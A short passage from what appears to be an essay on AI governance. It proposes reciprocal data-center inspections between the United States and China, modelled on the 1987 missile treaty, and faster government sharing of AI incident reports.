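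The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles may be a better precedent for the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left it, while their counterparts did the same in Utah. Each side accepted this because it got equal access in return. Washington and Beijing could try something similar at one data center each. They would learn more about what inspectors can verify from this than from another declaration.

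Governments could share incident reports sooner. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A government can't exchange these reports unless it collects them from its own developers.
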